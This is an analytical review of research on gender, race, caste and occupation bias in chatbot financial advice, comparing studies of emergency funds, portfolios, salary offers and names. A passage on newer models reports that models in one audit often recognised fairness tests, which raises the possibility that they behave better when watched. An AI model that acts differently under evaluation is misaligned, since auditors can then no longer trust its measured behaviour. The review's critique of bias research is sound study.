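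The University of Georgia's account, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), describes the three households. In the first, a 30-year-old with a full-time job, an unemployed spouse, two children, no mortgage and an income of $100,000 asks how much to keep for emergencies. In the second, a retired 67-year-old with a retired spouse asks how much to withdraw from retirement savings each year. In the third, a 30-year-old in the same position as the first has $300,000 to invest and a low tolerance for risk. The researchers described the head of each household as a white man, a white woman or an African American man. They did not test a Black woman, so they couldn't tell whether gender and race have a larger effect together.

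Even before the researchers changed the labels, the chatbots gave the same household different advice. They recommended emergency funds of $19,500 to $37,500, or 2.3 to 4.5 months of the family's gross income. White reports in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* that six chatbots recommended putting between 15% and 40% of the $300,000 in shares, while Gemini declined to recommend a portfolio and suggested consulting a professional. White points out that a popular rule, 100 minus your age, would put 70% in shares. That rule does not account for the client's low risk tolerance and ten-year horizon, which both justify holding less.

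The 25-point spread between chatbots is about 14 times as large as the average gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, so an individual user's choice of chatbot could matter far more than their stated gender. But if women and men choose among chatbots in similar proportions, the spread affects both sexes equally, while a gender gap that appears in most models lowers women's savings relative to men's.

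Claude recommended $37,500 for emergencies regardless of the stated gender or race. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for the woman and the Black man than for the white man, according to Peat. Chatterjee suggests that a model might associate minority men with longer job searches and therefore recommend a larger reserve.

If that is the reason, the model is filling in missing facts from group averages. The prompt said that the person worked full time but not how secure the job was. The extra reserve could suit a Black man who would take longer to find a new job, but one with secure work would be keeping money in a savings account when it could earn more elsewhere.

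The portfolio results differed more sharply. DeepSeek put 75% of the Black man's portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for the white man and the white woman. Meta AI, by contrast, gave the Black man its highest share allocation and the white woman its highest bond allocation. These results suggest that a regulator interested in race would need to test each product separately. They don't show that chatbots in general recommend less risk to Black clients.

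DeepSeek's 45-point gap is stronger evidence if the researchers repeated the prompt many times, because replies to the same prompt vary by chance. None of Quartz, Peat or White gives the number of repeats. The study also made 42 comparisons (seven chatbots, three questions and two changes of label), before counting the separate figures for shares, bonds and cash. A few large differences could therefore appear even if the labels had no effect on any chatbot's advice. Repeating the DeepSeek test with a few hundred replies per label would be cheap and would show whether the gap was real.

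The accounts also conflict on retirement withdrawals. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended that everyone withdraw 4% a year. White writes that five recommended 4% and two recommended 5%. Quartz reports that two chatbots recommended 5% for some demographic profiles and 4% for others. Only Quartz's version describes unequal treatment, because the chatbots in White's version may simply disagree with one another. On savings of $500,000, the two rates would mean withdrawing $20,000 or $25,000 in the first year, and the higher rate carries a greater risk of running out of money.

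### Guessing how much money people have

Chatterjee and colleagues told the chatbots what the working households earned. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, left out such figures and had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, estimate them. The prompts described invented Indian people by details such as gender, age, education, employment and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. GPT-4o gave each person financial advice and estimated their wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it.

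The dataset contains 31,734 answers. One set of prompts covers 702 pairs of men and women with otherwise identical descriptions. A second set adds caste and has 3,510 pairs, and a third names one of India's 777 districts and has 11,655 pairs. The number of answers equals the number of descriptions, so GPT-4o answered each prompt once. An individual pair therefore shows little, but random differences between answers should largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of pairs.

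Mahajan adds wealth, income and savings together as "total resources". This is odd, since people usually count savings as part of their wealth, and a month's income isn't an asset. But the gender gap in wealth alone is similar, so the choice doesn't change the main result.

In the first set of prompts, GPT-4o estimated that men had average total resources of 264,700 rupees before advice and women had 165,400. After advice, the estimates were 386,900 for men and 263,600 for women. The gap narrowed from 60% to 47% of the women's figure but widened from 99,300 to 123,300 rupees. Women gained less than men (98,200 rupees compared with 122,200), but because they started with less, their resources grew by 59%, compared with 46% for men.

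About four-fifths of the final gap in rupees existed before GPT-4o gave any advice, so most of the gap reflects what the model assumed about the men and women rather than what it recommended. Those assumptions could still affect the advice, since a plan for someone with 165,000 rupees may differ from one for someone with 265,000.

A few people with very high estimates also pull up the averages. The medians, which such extremes barely affect, were 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women before advice, a gap of 8%. After advice they were 120,000 and 100,000, a gap of 20%, so the median gap widened in per cent as well as in rupees. The 60% figure is accurate as an average, but it greatly overstates the difference between a typical man and a typical woman in the dataset.

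#### Whether naming a district removes the gap

Many of the very high estimates were for older people. At 25 and 30, GPT-4o gave women slightly more than men before advice, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. At 70, it gave men 54% more. The 70-year-olds are one of thirteen age groups but account for about a quarter of the average gap after advice.

This affects one of Mahajan's main conclusions. The average gap after advice was 7.9% in prompts that named a district, compared with 46.8% in those that named neither a district nor a caste. Mahajan infers that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the prompt includes a location. If so, one extra detail could remove most of the gap.

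But the two sets of prompts covered different ages. According to the paper's text, the caste prompts covered only 25-year-olds and the district prompts covered thirteen ages, but its prompt counts imply the reverse. Each district has 30 prompts, exactly the number of combinations of five education levels, three employment categories and two genders, so the district prompts can cover only one age. The paper's breakdown of gender gaps by age lists that age as 25. The 7,020 caste prompts are exactly enough to cover all thirteen ages.

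A fairer comparison uses only 25-year-olds:

| Prompts | Pairs | Gap before advice | Gap after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No district or caste, thirteen ages | 702 | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| No district or caste, age 25 | 54 | −3.6% | 3.6% |
| District named, age 25 | 11,655 | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Caste named, thirteen ages | 3,510 | 69.9% | 49.4% |
| Caste named, age 25 | 270 | −1.0% | 2.6% |

*Men's average total resources minus women's, as a percentage of women's. A negative figure means that women had more.*

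For 25-year-olds, the gap after advice was 3.6% without a district and 7.9% with one. The 3.6% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 54 pairs, and the district may have made no difference. The prompts with a district also left out people with PhDs and did not state whether the person lived in a city or the countryside, unlike those without one. Still, nothing in the table suggests that naming a district shrinks the gap. Age probably explains most of the apparent fall from 46.8% to 7.9%. Mahajan could test this directly by adding districts to the prompts for 70-year-olds.

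The advice itself may still have favoured young men. At 25, men's estimated gain was larger than women's by about 4,400 rupees when no district was given and 4,900 when one was. At least half of this difference came from monthly income, which GPT-4o estimated to be higher for young men who followed its advice than for young women who followed theirs. The difference may therefore have more to do with the work it suggested than with investments.

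#### Whether the guesses are accurate

Mahajan invented these people, so no one can check the estimates for them directly. Mahajan instead compared the estimates with each state's economic output per person. GPT-4o gave higher figures for people in richer states, with a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. GPT-4o therefore ranked the states roughly correctly, though its amounts could still be far too high or too low.

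The gender gap may be realistic on average too. Mahajan notes that higher figures for men, older people and the better educated are consistent with Indian household surveys. But advice based on a realistic average can still be bad for an individual. If a 70-year-old woman has as much money as her male neighbour, a chatbot that assumes she has a third less could give her a plan for someone poorer. She can prevent this by stating her actual savings and income.

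#### Caste

Indian official statistics and policies sort people into several broad categories. The Scheduled Castes are groups that other Hindus historically treated as "untouchable", and the Scheduled Tribes are recognised indigenous communities. The Other Backward Classes are a large and varied set of groups that the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone else belongs to the General category.

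Mahajan compared people with the same gender, age, education, employment and type of location. GPT-4o assigned the three disadvantaged groups less money than the General category before advice, and the difference was larger afterwards:

| Category in the prompt | Before advice, compared with General | After advice, compared with General | Answers that mention government schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
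| General | – | – | 34% |
| Other Backward Classes | −57,000 rupees | −72,600 rupees | 56% |
| Scheduled Castes | −87,500 rupees | −114,000 rupees | 71% |
| Scheduled Tribes | −86,800 rupees | −113,100 rupees | 74% |
| None stated | +2,800 rupees | −1,800 rupees | 36% |

As with gender, more than three-quarters of each final gap existed before the advice. Naming a caste left the average gender gap about the same, at 49.4%, so GPT-4o did not seem to use one label in place of the other.

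When the prompt gave no caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category. Mahajan takes this to mean that GPT-4o treats people as relatively advantaged unless told otherwise. A user from a Scheduled Caste might receive different advice after mentioning their caste, even if their finances were the same. However, the true difference after advice between the General category and prompts with no caste could plausibly be as large as 40,000 rupees in either direction.

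The last column of the table shows the clearest difference in the advice itself. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes about twice as often to people from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes as to people in the General category. Some Indian schemes are open only to these groups, so mentioning them could be good advice. But most of the schemes on Mahajan's keyword list, such as Jan Dhan bank accounts and MUDRA business loans, are open to people of any caste. Many are aimed at people with little money, so GPT-4o may have mentioned them more often because it associates Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with poverty. An equally poor General-category user might then miss useful information.

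The differences in investment advice were smaller. Answers mentioned risky assets such as shares or cryptocurrency to 50% of General-category people and 44% of those from Scheduled Castes. The figure for Scheduled Tribes was 49%, and chance could explain the difference from the General category.

#### When two measures of the text disagree

Mahajan also looked for gender differences in the wording of the answers, and two of the methods gave very different impressions. The first was a keyword count, in which most topics appeared at similar rates for men and women in the set without districts or castes. Investments came up for 99% of men and 98% of women, and risky assets for 53% of men and 49% of women, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was in credit and debt, which came up for 29% of women and 21% of men.

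In the second method, another model compared the man's and woman's answers side by side and judged whether they showed bias. It labelled 94% to 98% of pairs as biased, depending on the group. Mahajan reports that the answers more often directed men towards formal jobs, professional networks and investments, and women towards self-help groups, work at home and low-risk savings. In one pair, GPT-4o advised the man to start a monthly plan in a balanced mutual fund and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme.

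Keyword counts can miss differences like this one, because Mahajan's list of investment words includes both mutual funds and recurring deposits. They also can't distinguish an emergency fund of three months' expenses from one of six. Some of the lists are too broad to be useful. For example, every answer contained at least one word about work or income, so that count could not have revealed a gap. The judge may well have found real differences that the keywords missed.

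The judge's rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. GPT-4o words its answers differently each time, even for the same prompt. Some of Mahajan's examples could easily be chance, such as an answer that suggests a financial adviser to a man when the woman's answer doesn't. A simple check would be to give the judge two answers to the same man's prompt and label one of them as a woman's. The original result would mean little if the judge still found bias in 90% of these pairs, but it would be strong evidence of bias if that figure fell to 10%.

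Mahajan does not report such a check. Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 97% of 200 cases, but they could also have mistaken random variation for a pattern. Mahajan's paired answers scored 0.44 for similarity, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. However, two answers to a single prompt might score about the same.

### Advice on what salary to ask for

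Bias in salary advice also affects how much people can later save. According to the data blog FlowingData (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues asked five models (GPT-4o Mini and versions of Claude, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral) for salary negotiation advice, varying the person's sex, ethnicity and type of job. The models suggested lower salaries for women than for men.

Asking for a lower salary could cost someone more than holding a slightly cautious portfolio. Suppose two people each save 10% of their pay and invest it in the same fund. If one asks for a salary 5% lower, gets it and never catches up, that person will retire with 5% less. This is almost three times the loss from the 1.8-point gap in shares for someone who saves the same amount each year. The lower-paid person would also have less to spend throughout their career.

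The researchers found much more bias when models estimated a person's salary than when the models answered test questions on academic subjects. A developer who checked only whether a model answered such questions equally well for men and women could therefore miss a gap in its salary advice. The researchers also warn that the problem becomes more serious as chatbots start to retain information about users between conversations. A woman who mentions her gender while asking about a medical problem might not repeat it when asking about a salary months later, but the chatbot could still use it.

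## Experiments that imply identity through names and occupations

Users who never state their gender or race often give implied cues, which are details a model could use to guess either one. For example, a woman might mention that she is a nurse, or the chatbot might have saved her name from an earlier conversation. Tests on models from 2023 and 2024 found large gaps when only an occupation or a name changed. Tests on newer models have found little difference between names, but none of those tests involved requests for investment advice.

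### Why implied cues may matter more than labels

Leaving gender out of a prompt doesn't remove every sign of it. Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer point out in *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?* that prompt-writing guides encourage people to include background such as their profession.

Post-training might also suppress a model's reaction to labels but not to implied cues. A rater who reads "as a woman, you should avoid shares" will probably mark the reply down. The rater is unlikely to object to a cautious plan for a nurse, because the reply never mentions gender. To notice a problem, the rater would have to see the model's advice to a web developer with the same finances.

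Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that eight models showed biased associations despite appearing unbiased on explicit tests. On an existing bias test, when a question lacked the information to settle it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. But when the researchers asked it to pair words with "white" or "black", one typical reply paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". GPT-4 also tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. These prompts made the model divide things between two groups, which a question about a pension does not do, so the results are better evidence that the associations exist than that they affect ordinary advice.

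### Advice for a nurse and a web developer

In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) looked for the effect in financial advice by collecting 2,400 GPT-4 replies to prompts that gave an occupation but no gender. Oestreicher-Singer described the prompts in a CTech interview, *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist*. In one pair, a 30-year-old who earns $41,000 a year and has $150,000 to invest is either a preschool teacher or a construction worker. Other pairs compared a nurse with a web developer, both earning $76,000, and a senior nurse with an engineering manager, both earning $110,000.

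GPT-4 suggested alternative investments to 44% of the people in male-dominated occupations and 20% of those in female-dominated ones. Alternative investments are assets other than ordinary shares, bonds and cash. Oestreicher-Singer's examples in ISRAEL21c's *Why is ChatGPT mansplaining finances to women?* were cryptocurrency and peer-to-peer lending (lending to strangers through a website). GPT-4 was also twice as likely to suggest that people in the male-dominated occupations start a business. It more often told the teachers and nurses to pay off debts, buy insurance or consult a professional.

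The 24-point gap can't be compared directly with the 1.8-point gap in equity shares that Foltyn and Olsson found, because Etgar and colleagues counted how many people received a suggestion, not how much money it involved. A reply could mention Bitcoin and still recommend putting 95% of the money in an index fund.

The nurses may not have received the worse advice, either. Someone who earns $41,000 may be better off never hearing about peer-to-peer loans, and anyone with high-interest debt is sensible to pay it off before investing. If GPT-4 rarely gave construction workers that advice, it may have advised them badly. The advice would harm the nurses if it also kept them from buying ordinary shares.

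According to Oestreicher-Singer, the replies to people in female-dominated jobs also used simpler language and more commands, such as "invest" where others were told "consider investing". The researchers call this patronizing. In their 2023 research proposal, *Does using Chat-GPT increase the gender gap in financial decisions?*, Oestreicher-Singer and Etgar had predicted that advice to women would sound more emotional and less confident, but a command sounds more confident than a suggestion. Whether people follow commands more readily than suggestions is a separate question, and it matters more for their savings than whether the tone is rude.

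#### What else an occupation reveals

Besides a likely gender, a job suggests income, job security, pension rights and skills, some of which ought to affect the advice. Etgar and colleagues controlled for income by matching the occupations in each pair on typical pay and stating the same salary in both prompts.

The experiment did not match the nurse and the construction worker on job security, but that difference probably can't justify the gap. Construction work tends to dry up in a recession, while hospitals still need nurses. The nurse's future pay is therefore more like a bond, and life-cycle theory says a person with bond-like pay should hold more in shares. Insurance and a cash reserve also seem at least as important for the construction worker, who is more likely to be injured or laid off.

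A more serious problem is that the occupations require different skills. A web developer or a builder can go freelance more easily than a preschool teacher can, which could explain why GPT-4 suggested starting a business, regardless of gender. GPT-4 may also associate web developers with cryptocurrency because both involve software. The experiment had only three male-dominated occupations, and two of them were technical. Their 44% average could reflect 44% for each occupation, or 56% for web developers and engineering managers and 20% for construction workers. In the second case, construction workers would have received alternative investments as often as teachers and nurses, and the gap would have more to do with technology than with gender.

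Testing more occupations would settle this. An auditor could test 50, from dental hygienists to truck drivers, and check whether the advice becomes riskier as the proportion of men in the job rises, after allowing for pay, security and technical skill. Collecting more replies would not settle it, because 2,400 is already enough to rule out chance as the cause of a 24-point gap.

The researchers also considered whether GPT-4's advice reflected what people wanted. They asked men and women to rank investments and found no significant difference in their preferences. This counts against the idea that women in general want safer products, although the German bank recorded lower risk tolerance for its women clients. The rankings don't show whether nurses and web developers want the same things.

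Even if GPT-4 reacted only to occupation, not gender, women would receive different advice from men on average. Suppose that women make up 95% of preschool teachers and 5% of construction workers, and that equal numbers of teachers and construction workers ask for advice. At the rates above, GPT-4 would mention alternative investments to 21% of the women and 43% of the men. Training the model to ignore gender would not close this gap, because the gap would come from its response to occupation.

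### What to offer Emily or Lakisha

Names are a more traditional cue, and the hiring experiment that sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago relied on them. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or White men or women, including 14 from the hiring experiment. They inserted each name into 42 prompt templates about purchases, salaries, elections, chess and sport, and sent every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 replies.

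The templates came in three levels of detail. In the purchase prompts, for example, a user wants to buy a bicycle from a named person and asks what to offer first. The first version doesn't describe the bicycle, the second gives its make, model and year, and the third adds an estimated value of $500.

| Prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
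| Bicycle, described | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| Bicycle, described, worth $500 | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
| Car, no details | $19,165 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $16,444 |
| Car, described, worth $15,000 | $12,475 | $12,447 | $12,258 | $12,372 |
| House, no details | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| House, described | $296,336 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $280,685 |
| House, described, worth $500,000 | $449,750 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,450 |
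| Lawyer's salary, no details | $82,485 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $79,375 |
| Lawyer's salary, with experience | $71,715 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $64,370 |
| Lawyer's salary, with experience and past pay of $128,000 | $128,785 | $129,460 | $129,195 | $129,730 |

*Average first offer that GPT-4 suggested, by the group that the seller's or job candidate's name suggests.*

When given no details about a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering almost four times as much to a White man selling it as to a Black woman. Names common among Black women had the worst average results across all scenarios except sport. This pattern held for most individual names, so one or two unusual names did not cause it. However, Black men received the highest offers for a house when the prompt didn't describe it, and among software developers, GPT-4 suggested the lowest starting salary for White women.

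The names belong to sellers and job candidates, not to the user asking for advice. A low offer to Lakisha saves the user money at her expense. The experiment therefore shows that names can change the amounts GPT-4 recommends, but not how GPT-4 would advise Lakisha on her own savings.

#### Why a number helps and a description may not

Stating an item's value nearly eliminated the gaps, because GPT-4 no longer had to estimate it and the name had little left to influence. The model instead applied a fairly standard discount, offering about 79% of the stated value for the bicycle, 83% for the car and 90% for the house.

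Description alone shrank the gap for bicycles but created one for houses. When the prompt did not describe the house, sellers with Black and White names received similar offers, averaging about $352,000 and $348,000. When it described a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, the averages were about $276,000 and $303,000. Some of GPT-4's replies included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A house in Austin could be in a rich or a poor part of the city, so the description created a new way for the name to affect the offer. For lawyers, adding years of experience increased the gap between White men and Black women from about $3,100 to $7,300.

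Numbers in a prompt don't always protect users from bias. They work for a bicycle because its value almost answers the question. No such figure settles how much of a portfolio to hold in equities, and a person's income and savings leave plenty of room for a model to infer their appetite for risk from other details. The prompts that Etgar and colleagues used already contained an age, a salary and a sum to invest, and the advice still differed sharply between occupations.

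#### What else a name reveals

Names carry information about class as well as race. A model might suggest $61 for Tamika's bicycle because it associates the name with Black women, or with people who have less money and cheaper bicycles. Morla and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for bias in automated decisions, that the racial signal differs from name to name and is mixed up with social class.

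Salinas and colleagues chose names that people in surveys most consistently identified as Black or White. These names signal race strongly, but they don't separate race from class, so the researchers describe their results as effects of names, not of race itself. An auditor could separate the two by comparing names common in well-off Black families with names common in poor White ones. If the offers followed the typical income of families who use each name, class would be the better explanation.

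The distinction matters when someone defends a gap as reasonable. Salinas and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that gives racial minorities more conservative investment advice. Because race correlates with wealth in the United States, and people with little money are less able to absorb losses, such a model might on average serve minorities better than one that ignored race. They argue that any such difference should come from a deliberate decision that weighs harms such as stigma and paternalism, not from a side effect of training. A simpler objection is that a chatbot can ask people how much money they have.

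### Dialect, and the split between open and hidden prejudice

Research on dialect provides some of the best evidence that stating a person's identity and implying it can have opposite effects. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. As *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts, the models linked the African American English texts to more negative adjectives, but produced fairly favourable stereotypes when a prompt stated the person's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) adds that the split was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been post-trained with human feedback. We would expect this if raters had penalised open prejudice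 but missed subtler forms.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found more bias when a model compared two texts than when it rated each separately. People asking for financial advice are normally assessed separately, so side-by-side tests may overstate the bias they encounter.

Implied cues don't always produce more bias than explicit ones. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test on one type of attention disorder in which stating gender distorted the answers far more than implying it. With implied cues, 61% of the relevant answers were associated with women, which matched the clinical benchmark. With explicit cues, the figure was 93%. Post-training may have overcorrected, so that an explicit mention of gender pushed the model too far the other way. Auditors therefore can't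 assume that subtler cues would reveal at least as much bias as a test with explicit labels.

### What newer models do

No published study appears to have repeated the occupation test or the purchase test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Salinas and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-4o, released in 2024, and it was not always fairer. The difference between White men and Black women fell from $165 to $53 for the undescribed bicycle, but roughly doubled, to $6,300, for lawyers with no details. The difference between White and Black sellers of the undescribed car stayed at about $2,300.

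In the closest recent test of personal advice, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. This time the cue described the user, through a name in a note from the chatbot's memory (a format OpenAI researchers had used in their own name tests), a dialect, an earlier conversation or a label.

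Users with Black and White names received nearly the same answers on average. Labels and dialect produced a gap more often, and its direction depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic examined, including all three on salary, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by more than chance would explain. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which race came out ahead in 32% of cases, and about which gender came out ahead in 23%.

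A model may treat names equally partly because it doesn't infer race from them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, but only 10% of the time from dialect and 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. The salary it recommended differed by about $1,200 depending on whether it guessed that the user was Black or White. But a cue can also affect answers when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers to those prompts showed the largest differences of any model. It may have been reacting to informal grammar, which would affect many White users too.

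Two other studies found no reliable name effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients that differed only in the names. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 planned tests showed a gap. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black and White names at rates within about half a percentage point of each other.

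A model may behave well in such experiments because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised some tests by also varying the applications' quality. In those tests, the models gave that description unprompted only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable preference.

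Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested the theory that models show bias when a name implies a patient's identity but not when a label states it. They expected models to recommend weaker pain treatment for patients with Black and Hispanic names, but found no such pattern across 17 models with either names or labels. Their first experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations, so it could have missed an effect as large as some of those above.

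Part of the improvement in the newer tests may come from their more informative prompts rather than from changes developers made to the models. The salary prompts from Tonneau and colleagues gave the job, city, education and experience. In the older study, the largest gaps appeared when the prompt gave no details, and adding information shrank most of them. Tonneau and colleagues also found near-equal results for names in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, although Salinas and colleagues had found clear gaps in a larger Llama model from the same year. Sending the original bicycle prompt to a current model, with the same 40 names and no description of the bicycle, would help to show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

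## Experiments that vary the whole investor profile

A conjoint experiment varies many features of an investor at once and estimates how much each one changes the recommendation. Tests that change one detail of a prompt can show that a name or a label affects the advice, but not how large that effect is compared with the effect of facts that should count, such as when the client needs the money. In the main conjoint experiment on recent models, gender and ethnicity mattered far less than financial facts, and the choice of model could matter more than either.

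### How a conjoint experiment works

Market researchers developed the method to learn what buyers care about. They show people invented cars that differ in price, size and colour, then use the choices people make to work out how much each feature matters. An auditor can do the same with invented clients.

If each client is a man or a woman, is cautious or willing to take risks, and needs the money in 5 or 30 years, there are eight possible clients. If a model recommends an average of 62% in shares to the four men and 61% to the four women, gender accounts for 1 percentage point. Regrouping the same eight replies by risk tolerance might give 40% for the cautious clients and 83% for the others, a difference of 43 points. Every reply helps to estimate the effect of every feature. The comparisons are fair because each group of four has the same mix of the other features, whereas gender, income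 and risk tolerance tend to be correlated among a bank's real clients.

Mixing features freely also produces some unrealistic clients, such as a 62-year-old who is saving for a house deposit over 30 years. A model's advice to such a client may be a poor guide to the advice it gives real people.

### Reading an odds ratio

When a model chooses between portfolios instead of naming a percentage, researchers usually report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model recommends the riskiest portfolio to 20 of 100 men, the odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If it does so for 30 of 100 women, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio for women compared with men is 0.43 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means safer advice for women.

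The same odds ratio can describe a large or small change in probability. A ratio of 1.44 raises a 50% chance to 59%, but a 2% chance only to about 3%. The effect on a particular client therefore depends on how likely that client already was to get the portfolio.

### Three models and 1,000 invented clients

In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Agliata and Hasso (2026), of Bond University in Australia, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. They described each client by nine features: age, risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, family situation, type of employment, gender and ethnicity. They drew 1,000 profiles from the 17,496 possible combinations and sent each one to each model five times, for a total of 15,000 recommendations.

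Every client had $200,000 to invest, and the model had to pick one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, usual swings in value and worst past loss, which was 16% for the safest and 50% for the riskiest. It indicated gender and ethnicity only through the client's name, which was one of eight, such as Michael Anderson, Keisha Washington or Mei Wang.

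To rank the features, the researchers removed each one from a statistical model of the recommendations and measured how much worse the model fitted. Risk tolerance scored between about 5,000 and 7,100, depending on the AI model, and time horizon between about 4,500 and 5,500. Gender scored 0.5 for GPT-5.5, 4 for Gemini and 15 for Claude, while ethnicity scored 3, 10 and 1, respectively.

The odds ratios show the direction of the smaller effects:

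| Client feature | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $300,000, not $50,000 | 10.00 | 5.16 | 2.84 |
| Saving for education, not retirement | 0.31 | 0.18 | 2.95 |
| Saving for a house deposit, not retirement | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Aged 62, not 28 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Married with dependants, not single without | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gig or contract worker, not salaried | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
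| Woman, not man | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Black, not White | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Hispanic, not White | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Asian, not White | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.01 |

*Odds ratios for a riskier portfolio, with the client's other features held fixed. Above 1 means riskier advice.*

The table omits risk tolerance and time horizon because their effects were too strong to express as odds ratios. In parts of the data, for example, a model recommended the 30% portfolio to every client described as conservative, so the odds of that recommendation were undefined.

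#### Gender and ethnicity

Claude gave riskier advice to women than to men, with an odds ratio of 1.44. The researchers detected no gender effect in GPT-5.5 or Gemini, though they could have missed small ones. Gemini gave slightly safer advice to clients with Black, Hispanic and Asian names, but the researchers detected no effect of ethnicity in GPT-5.5 or Claude.

Claude recommended more risk to women, which is surprising because Foltyn and Olsson's tests with the words "man" and "woman" found that models recommended slightly fewer shares to women. Those tests used explicit labels and often gave less financial information, which left models more room to guess risk tolerance from gender. That could explain a smaller gap here, but not why it favored more risk for women. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) had older models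 score the risk appetite of 1,720 invented people from ten countries. They also found no common direction, with Llama and DeepSeek leaning opposite ways on gender.

The evidence for both of the 2026 effects is weaker than it appears. The tests on each model treated its 5,000 replies as separate pieces of evidence, but Claude gave the same answer all five times for 83% of the profiles, and Gemini did so for 92%. Repeating a question about one client reveals little about how a model treats others. If all five answers had always matched, the evidence would be only a fifth as strong as reported, and chance could plausibly explain either effect.

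As a check, the researchers ran Gemini once more on each profile with its randomness turned down as far as possible. The ethnicity gaps had the same direction and were larger, but with 1,000 replies they were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also compared the three models using a test that did allow for the repeats, and found no reliable difference in how the models responded to gender or ethnicity. It would therefore be premature to conclude that gender bias is specific to Claude and ethnic bias to Gemini.

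Gemini's three ethnic gaps may also reflect the choice of names. Every White client was named Michael Anderson or Sarah Anderson, and each gap is measured against those clients. If Gemini associates "Anderson" with wealthier families, that alone could produce all three gaps.

#### What the format could hide

The prompt supplied every financial fact the researchers considered relevant, in a fixed order and in clear terms such as "aggressive" risk tolerance. Real users leave much of this out, and other audits have found larger gaps with sparse prompts. Agliata and Hasso suggest withholding one financial fact at a time to see whether names then matter more, but they have not run that test.

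Offering only three portfolios also makes small biases harder to find. A model that would otherwise recommend 62% in shares to a man and 58% to a woman has to give both the 60% portfolio. The difference shows up only for clients near the dividing line between two portfolios, where a small bias can change which one the model recommends.

### One client, three models

To show what the odds ratios mean in practice, the researchers calculated the probability that each model would recommend the riskiest portfolio to one reference client, a single 45-year-old White man with a $300,000 salary, moderate risk tolerance and 30 years until retirement.

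| Client | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference client | 3.9% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Same client, woman | 4.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Same client, Black | 3.6% | 28.5% | 18.4% |
| Same client, Hispanic | 2.9% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Same client, Asian | 3.2% | 27.8% | 17.2% |
| Same client, aged 28 | 8.6% | 55.3% | 26.3% |
| Same client, aged 62 | 1.9% | 34.5% | 5.3% |

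*Estimated chance that the model recommends the portfolio with 90% in shares.*

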